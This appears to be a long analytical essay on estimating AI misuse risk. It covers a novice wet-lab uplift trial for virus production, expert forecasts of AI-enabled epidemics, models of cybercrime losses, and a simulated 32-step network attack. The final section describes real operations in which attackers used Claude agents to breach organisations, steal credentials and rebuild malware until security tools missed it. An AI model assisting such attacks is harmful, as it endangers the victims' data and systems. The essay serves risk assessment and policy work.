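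| Task | Internet only (76 people) | AI and internet (77 people) | Ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
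| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded at this task, significantly more than the 63% of internet users who did. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the increased chance that one would be significant by luck.

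The figures for producing the virus depend on a pass mark that the researchers lowered to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended. They lowered it because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to meet the original mark, and they did so before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI.

### What nine successes can show

The main result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If three more AI users had finished, the ratio would have been 1.4. Thirteen AI users would have had to finish for the result to be significant under the trial's own test.

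The trial is more informative about large absolute gains. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes a gain as large as Righetti's ten-point threshold, at least for these tasks, these models and eight weeks of work. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% would add only 6.6 points, so the interval does not exclude a doubling, which would still matter for a risk estimate.

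Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than those they observed. Experts and forecasters surveyed beforehand also overestimated the rates, predicting 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. Under this model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that it helps at all is about 85%. The interval's upper end matches that of the earlier interval only by coincidence, since the earlier one was for finishing the core sequence rather than a single typical task.

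The same statistical model estimates a gain of 1.32 for completing all three tasks in the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. An estimator who instead multiplied the typical gain of 1.42 along the chain of steps would get 2.9 (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42). This would exaggerate the effect, because the gains differ between tasks and people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others.

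Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got before they failed. They split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. This is some evidence that AI helps novices get started, but the 22 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a real attack, getting further would matter only if the person eventually finished or if early progress persuaded them to continue.

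### Benchmarks and tacit knowledge

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for models, had suggested a larger effect. Experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Zhang and colleagues note that by 2025 the leading model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic reports a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

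*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that most biology benchmarks were saturated, meaning that they could no longer distinguish between strong models, but it counted the virology test as an exception. Anthropic considered the same test saturated because even one of its older models had outscored the experts. Both views are reasonable, because models can still improve their scores, but a higher score no longer helps settle whether they know as much as an expert.

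The gap between benchmarks and laboratory work was widest for assembling DNA. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial could use Claude Opus 4, which had matched or beaten the human baseline on a benchmark about this kind of work. Yet DNA assembly was the only task at which AI users did worse than internet users. In the chat records, models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. AI users requested their first materials sooner, but they were no better at requesting the right ones.

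Benchmark questions state the problem in technical language and often list possible answers, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice and recognise when the advice is bad.

The trial also gives some evidence on the dispute about tacit knowledge. Growing cells takes clean technique and the ability to tell whether the cells look healthy, which people usually learn from someone more experienced. If such skills were the main barrier, few novices should have succeeded alone, but 55% of those using the internet did. Hong and colleagues say this rate was much higher than they expected, although they had assumed 53% when calculating the sample size.

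Their assumptions were much further off for assembling DNA and producing the virus. They expected 58.5% of internet users to succeed at assembling DNA, but only 18% did, and they expected 42% to succeed at producing the virus, but only 12% did. Much of the difficulty in assembling DNA lay in choosing the right pieces and materials, which is knowledge people can write down. Hands-on skill may therefore be less of an obstacle than many experts believe, and ordinary technical knowledge more of one.

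People who think tacit knowledge matters can point to the very low overall success rate and to the fact that both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos can show movements and appearances that are hard to put into words. But the YouTube finding also supports the opposing view, because anyone can learn from a video without a mentor or a chatbot. If videos have lowered the barrier, they have done so for people with and without AI.

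Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their participants never entered a laboratory, so their results can't show this. Anthropic cites the disagreement among experts as one reason it is unsure how much Claude would help a real attacker.

### Volunteers and attackers

An attacker might do better than the volunteers in the laboratory trial, who worked four hours a day for at most eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home. An attacker could spend a year on the work, pay for advice or recruit a friend with the right training.

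But the volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would lack. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and could have ordered something unusual without anyone calling the police. The organisers supplied the DNA for producing the virus, so a participant who had failed to assemble DNA could still try to produce the virus. The trial did not test setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials or making each step work with the product of the one before, so it cannot show whether AI would help with those tasks.

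The volunteers were probably more able than most people, averaging about 115 on a non-verbal reasoning test designed to have an average of 100. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully. If attackers tend to be less able than these Boston students, the trial overstates their chances both with AI and without it.

A determined attacker might also use AI more persistently. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't rule out a benefit from persistence, because people who are struggling may also ask more questions. Better training in how to use AI might have helped more than extra hours of prompting.

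Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, volunteers using AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Similar expectations could influence whether someone attempts an attack, which the trial did not measure.

### Newer models

The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models might give better advice on assembling DNA, where wrong answers did the most visible harm. Claude Opus 4.6 beats the human baseline on all four parts of a laboratory benchmark that Anthropic uses, including questions about DNA sequences, protocols and figures. But novices might not benefit equally, given the experience with Opus 4, which also did well on questions of this kind.

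Anthropic did not repeat its planning trial for Opus 4.6. It already applies ASL-3 safeguards to any model about as capable as Opus 4, and it reserves these trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This policy saves money without changing the decision on safeguards, but it leaves people who estimate misuse risk without a measurement for the more dangerous models.

*Section 2*, a web summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, provides some evidence from 2026. In one trial, people who used that model to write virology protocols made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete working protocol. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was judged both likely to succeed and much improved by the model.

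Mythos Preview was clearly the most helpful of the three models, but people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with its predecessor. Either Opus 4.6 was less useful for this task or the trial was too small to rank models reliably. Both explanations are reasons for caution about assuming that uplift rises steadily with each release. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, however, rose steadily, from 48% for Opus 4.6 to 57% for Mythos Preview.

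### Experts and new weapons

Experts may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, the biologists with PhDs improved more than the students, although neither result was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports that biologists with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone on a task about reconstructing a virus. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, the average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7.

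These ratios are close to Righetti's assumption that AI would double the laboratory success of biology PhDs, but they measure written work. The public laboratory trials have tested novices. Besides Hong and colleagues' trial, the only others are a few small pilots, such as one by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) with ten people, which found no significant effect. The step from a better protocol to a working virus might be shorter for experts than for students, since experts already know how to do the practical work, but nobody has measured this.

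Companies also ask experts to question a model for several days and judge how dangerous it is. This is cheaper than a trial but has no control group, so the results depend heavily on the experts' judgement. Deloitte staff with experience in biosecurity spent three days with Claude Opus 4. They found that it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a biological weapon but still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding. Another expert spent two days asking it about new kinds of weapon. Anthropic reports that the model was unlikely to help specialists to a seriously concerning degree and was about as capable in this area as Claude Sonnet 3.7.

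Anthropic now treats help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) as a separate, lower level of danger than help with new ones (CB-2). At CB-1, a model might put known weapons within reach of individuals or small groups with limited resources. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and their likely users are better-resourced groups, including teams with experts. Novice trials like Hong and colleagues' bear mainly on CB-1, because expert teams would already have the skills the novices lacked.

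In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups to produce new weapons, and called the risk low but substantially uncertain. Four months later, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. These statements can both be true, because a model could save an expert team months of work without enabling it to make a weapon it couldn't make before. But Anthropic itself judges how much help would put its own model over the threshold.

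## From test results to probabilities

A laboratory trial counts how many volunteers finish a set of tasks, which informs only one of the factors in a risk estimate. Experiments can't measure some of the others, such as how many people would attempt misuse, so researchers rely on judgement. Righetti judged each factor separately. The other approach is to ask many people for the overall probability and how it would change if AI did well in a particular test.

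Experts have made such forecasts before. In the 2005 Lugar survey, they estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Righetti warns that experts can reach very different conclusions even when they use similar models, as they have on nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

### How structured forecasting works

In a structured forecast, the organisers fix the event, its size and its date so that everyone answers the same question. A conditional question adds an assumption. For example, a forecaster might give a 0.3% chance of an epidemic in 2028, but 1.5% assuming that an AI model has passed a certain test by early 2026. The gap suggests how much the forecaster thinks the test matters. It may also reflect wider AI progress, because if AI passes the test that early, it is probably improving quickly in other ways too.

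Organisers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. If five forecasters give 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3%, while the average is about 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% estimate. Using the median limits the effect of a single wild answer, but it would also stay at 0.3% if the two highest estimates doubled. Expected harm is an average, so an estimator who thinks the worried minority might be right should expect more harm than the median implies.

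The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tried these methods on a large scale. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists, first answered alone, then discussed their answers with people of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups and answered again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes, while accepting that they may be wrong. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities than biorisk experts, except for natural pathogens, where the medians were nearly equal.

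The organisers have since scored the 38 of the 172 questions that have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that group medians were much more accurate than individuals. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

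### The survey of July 2025

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, applied these methods to AI and epidemics. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Respondents answered again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do in early 2026.

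The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Respondents expected safeguards to remove most of the increase.

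The figures of 1.5% and 1.25% are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of non-experts to make a live virus is a much more direct step towards an epidemic than a high score on a written test, yet it raised the estimate slightly less. Respondents may have thought that a model as good as a team of virologists would help experts as well as novices. The difference might also be noise, because only 46 experts answered. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts expect AI to multiply the risk than it is of which capability matters most.

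Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

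Taken literally, this moves the experts' estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. But when the institute ran another survey later in 2025, after publishing the o3 result, the median was still 0.3%. That survey asked about a slightly broader event and had different respondents, some of whom may not have known about o3. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to one that has arrived and not been followed by an epidemic.

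### Predicting the laboratory trial

The later survey, reported in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, included questions whose answers would soon be known. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three central tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial.

| Median prediction | Internet only | AI and internet | Difference |
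|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters' predictions came closest to the actual success rates, the virologists' were furthest away, and the biosecurity experts' were in between. The ranking is less clear for predictions of AI's effect. The virologists badly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, but they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

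Before they learned the trial's results, respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. Identifying the best predictors therefore did little to settle how large the risk is.

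These figures look close to Righetti's 0.15% a year, but they describe different events. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, and the question did not exclude states or large organisations. Righetti counts only lone attackers, but he includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the best predictors it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

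This is a small revision for people who had expected 27% of AI users to succeed and then learned that 5% did. One reason may be that the trial tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028. Respondents predicted that 7% of AI users would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. Those predictions are cautious, and forecasters have been too cautious about AI before.

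### Why a fivefold uplift only doubles the risk

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of AI users and 5% of internet users succeeded. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

Much of the gap makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. Suppose they account for a share s of it today, and AI multiplies their chance of success by k while everyone else's stays the same. Then the total risk is multiplied by

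1 + s × (k − 1)

In the hand calculation from Righetti's summary table, people without a biology PhD account for about 30% of today's risk. A fivefold uplift for them would multiply the total by 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, and a tenfold uplift would multiply it by 3.7. The survey's medians rose by factors of about 2.3 and 4.3. These results are surprisingly close, but they don't confirm Righetti's model, because the survey respondents were considering a wider set of events and may have reasoned differently.

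The later obstacles, such as the police or the chance that the disease fails to spread, could help explain the gap, but they reduce the ratio only if they are harder for the people AI has newly made capable. As in Righetti's model, an obstacle that stops the same share of attackers with or without AI leaves the ratio unchanged. Someone who needed a chatbot's help throughout the laboratory work may also be worse at hiding it, or less likely to choose a virus that spreads.

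The respondents seemed to place the gap after the laboratory stage. Most thought success in the trial was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus. When they learned the results, they cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecaster who puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and one who puts it at 1.5% both expect a year without one. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Anterola and colleagues likewise object that nobody can test biological risk models against attacks that have never happened. The estimates remain judgements, although better methods of questioning experts can sharpen them and attach ranges to them.

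Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen real biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

Organisers can score forecasters on easier questions instead, but the scores have not shown whom to trust on the hard ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Superforecasters also do not always give lower estimates than experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's survey of May and June 2026, superforecasters put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 at 70%, and experts put it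 at 62%. Such an event would let the institute score these answers, but it might provide little evidence about biological risk, because respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Anchoring is another problem. People estimating a very small probability often stay close to a number they have already seen, and their answers can change greatly if they are asked for odds instead of a percentage. Both of the institute's surveys on epidemics produced a baseline of 0.3%. The two groups may really have agreed, or some respondents in the second survey may have remembered the widely publicised result of the first. Parry and colleagues also report that the range of estimates narrowed after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They interpret this as greater consensus, but the range would also narrow if unsure respondents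 moved towards the group.

The estimates also share sources and assumptions. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey and used it as evidence for his model, so agreement between the two counts for less than agreement between independent studies. The survey's organisers recruited experts partly from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks. People who choose to work on a danger may know more about it, but they may also be more inclined to think it is serious. Only 17% of the experts had a background in laboratory biology but not in biosecurity.

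### Too little data for a threshold

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence behind such concerns and found it immature and often speculative. One early study gave chatbots to three small groups of students but had no comparison group with only the internet. Three later studies, including the RAND and OpenAI planning trials, had such a group, but none reported a statistically significant gain from AI access. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, helped with all three. The review found no study that connected better access to information with the later steps of an attack.

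Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That judgement is now old, and Anthropic's planning trial and the computer-based tests by Zhang and colleagues have since found large gains in desk work. Peppin and colleagues' main recommendation is less dated. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain, including materials, equipment and practical skill, instead of concentrating on the information a model can provide. Hong and colleagues' trial has since covered part of that chain.

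In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common biological threshold for all AI companies and concluded that the data were insufficient. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI's help with planning was already large and close to the most that existing tests could measure. Measured help with the whole attack was small and uncertain, and it had not risen steadily from one model to the next. They required a test that covers the whole attack, has been validated by researchers outside one company, and has a ceiling that models have not already reached, but no test met all three requirements.

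A usable threshold would require evidence that AI raises the chance of completing the whole attack by some agreed factor, such as two, and that the increase comes from the stages that now stop most attackers: obtaining materials, preparing the agent and delivering it. Researchers have not yet produced accepted estimates of AI's effect on those stages.

For now, an estimator cannot assume that the physical stages will keep the risk low. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers may have several ways to obtain materials or deliver an agent, so the difficulty of any one route offers less protection than it seems to. Automated laboratories could also turn some practical problems into ones that AI can solve. Surveying more experts will not remove this uncertainty if they have all read the same few studies.

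### Deciding without a number

Companies and governments have to decide whether to release a model and how much to spend on safeguards, and those decisions imply a probability even if nobody writes one down. For example, consider a safeguard that would cost $100 million a year. Righetti converts 12,000 expected deaths into about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths costs $800 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the annual probability of one by at least 0.0125 percentage points. A company that rejects it as too expensive for the lives it would save is therefore assuming a smaller reduction.

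Writing the assumption down lets other people challenge it. The median expert in the 2025 survey thought that AI could raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. This increase of 1.2 percentage points is nearly a hundred times the break-even figure. If the true increase were only a tenth as large and the safeguard removed only a tenth of it, the company would still roughly break even. But a quarter of the respondents in the later survey put the entire risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less. If they are right and the epidemic would kill about 100,000 people, the safeguard would not be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk.

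## Cyber misuse

Unlike biological attacks, cyberattacks happen every day, and many victims know what they lost. An estimate of cyber misuse can therefore start from existing losses and consider how much AI adds to them. AI could raise the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success, because a model can attack many victims at once, get further into each network and take on targets that used to be too large or too well defended.

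According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks. A gang that runs out of skilled people can now use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If an attack fails, the agent can move on to the next victim at almost no cost.

### What cybercrime costs today

Published estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 of them. Some came from security companies, which gain publicity from large figures. Police figures tend to be too low, because many victims never report the crime. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion.

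Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $200 billion of this is losses to individuals, another $200 billion is businesses' losses and recovery costs, and the remaining $100 billion is additional spending on security. The figure for individuals is extrapolated to the whole world from an American survey, and the figure for businesses from a British one.

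The estimate includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because thieves often use stolen data to commit fraud. It leaves out lost sales, stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and deaths. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, the estimate includes the repair bill but not the harm to patients.

A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, the lowest amount that fits OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion. But Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too poor to detect such increases directly. Even a rise from $500 billion to $600 billion would be well within the interval. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in hiring by fraud operations.

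### From test scores to losses

Because the effect of AI is so hard to see in the totals, researchers have to model it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing every step and the loss per success.
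3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Once experts have linked scores to quantities, researchers can update the estimate for a new model by testing it, without holding another survey.

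*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by low-skilled criminals to operations by highly capable groups, using the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The experts answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other scenarios, language models took the experts' place, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

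In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of the time raised the expected loss above the level without AI. The loss rose significantly again on the assumption that AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues distinguish three types of uplift:

- efficacy uplift, a higher chance that an attack succeeds;
- volume uplift, a larger number of attacks;
- target uplift, the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims.

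The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per attack all contributed to the increase across the scenarios. AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage, although the gains varied widely within each stage.

There is also no consistent pattern by type of attacker. In these cyber models, AI sometimes helps skilled attackers more and sometimes unskilled ones, whereas in Righetti's biological model it helps science graduates far more than people with PhDs.

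Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of losses than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. For those three quantities, the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift than the human experts and were more certain. If the human experts were right, the eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts may understate the risk and the uncertainty.

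The results are also becoming dated. Anterola and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the top score on Cybench had reached about 93%, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. BountyBench still could, because no model had solved more than 5 of its 47 tasks on the first try.

### A 32-step attack

Most benchmarks test one skill at a time, but an attacker has to combine many. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues collected results for six models. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), except the runs behind GPT-4o's average, which were limited to 10 million.

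| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The improvement since 2024 is much larger than chance could explain, but ten runs are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The 95% interval is 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. Even a model that failed all ten times could have a true success rate of up to about 30%.

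In an earlier test, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. The average of 22 steps probably comes from that test, because if it came from a test with 6 complete attacks, the other 4 runs would have averaged only 7 steps.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A failed test at one budget is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with more money could do. However, the test gives the model a fixed way into the network, while a real attacker has to find one.

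Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack with 100 million tokens. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of the interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with their statistical method, a single success is enough to meet this condition.

### An estimate for Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues then estimated how much harm Mythos Preview would add if it were available through a public API, which lets customers' software use the model. They divided the $500 billion baseline among ten types of attack. For each type, they assumed how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often they would succeed.

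| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate without AI → of extra attempts | Loss per success | Annual loss without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 10% → 12% | $10,000 | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | 20 million | 15% | 10% → 12% | $20,000 | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
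| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 17% → 20% | $250,000 | $85 billion | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 20% → 30% | $550,000 | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 50% → 60% | $4 million | $100 billion | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 50% → 60% | $4 million | $50 billion | $6 billion |
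| Unknown flaws used against well-defended organisations | 2,500 | 5% | 20% → 1% | $50 million | $25 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 5% | 10% → 1% | $500 million | $35 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 10% → 0.2% | $3 billion | $18 billion | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 2% | 10% → 0.1% | $10 billion | $12 billion | under $0.01 billion |

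For example, AI adds 5,000 ransomware attacks on large firms. If 60% of them succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added loss is $12 billion. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year. It scales with the baseline, so it would be $13.6 billion with a baseline of $100 billion and $135.8 billion with a baseline of $1 trillion.

The only inputs that come from outside evidence are the $500 billion baseline and the 60% success rate against large firms, which is based on Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 attacks. Anterola and colleagues say that the other inputs are their own assumptions, including how they divided the baseline. The four low-skill types at the top of the table account for $49.65 billion of the added loss, but this reflects how Anterola and colleagues filled in the table and is not a separate finding.

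Some of the assumed values look doubtful. Twelve national-scale attempts a year with a 10% success rate would mean more than one $10 billion attack a year, but $10 billion is Lukosiute and colleagues' high estimate for WannaCry, one of the most damaging attacks on record. The division also treats the whole $500 billion as losses from successful attacks, although about $100 billion of it is spending on security.

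The test result has little effect on the total. By the same method, a model that never completed the 32-step attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, and GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate against large firms by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack. That gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the rate they used, but using it lowers the total only to about $52 billion.

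More importantly, the estimate applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, even though existing criminals can use AI too. If their success rates for the first six types of attack rose to the levels in the table, losses would grow by another $96.5 billion, to a total of about $164 billion.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI adds only about $0.25 billion to losses from the last four types of attack. This estimate is low because they assume that AI attracts less skilled attackers, most of whom fail, and gives state-level groups little help. If AI raised the success rates of attackers who can already carry out these operations by a tenth, such as from 20% to 22%, it would add $9 billion. Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on this assumption because these attacks also cause the largest losses per incident.

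### What attackers have done with Claude

Real operations give some evidence of how far AI can replace skilled staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

In one case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them, breaching at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The attacks ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that give software access to a model, so other customers paid for the AI.

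Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI to carry out attacks quickly. One of them broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A different criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

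Spies also used Claude. A Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations and had AI agents search for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

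Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. The cases are good evidence that one person can now attack many organisations quickly, but weaker evidence that AI turns novices into skilled hackers. One member of the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company, and the criminal who attacked the AI companies had previously broken into hotel-booking platforms. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much these people would have achieved without AI.

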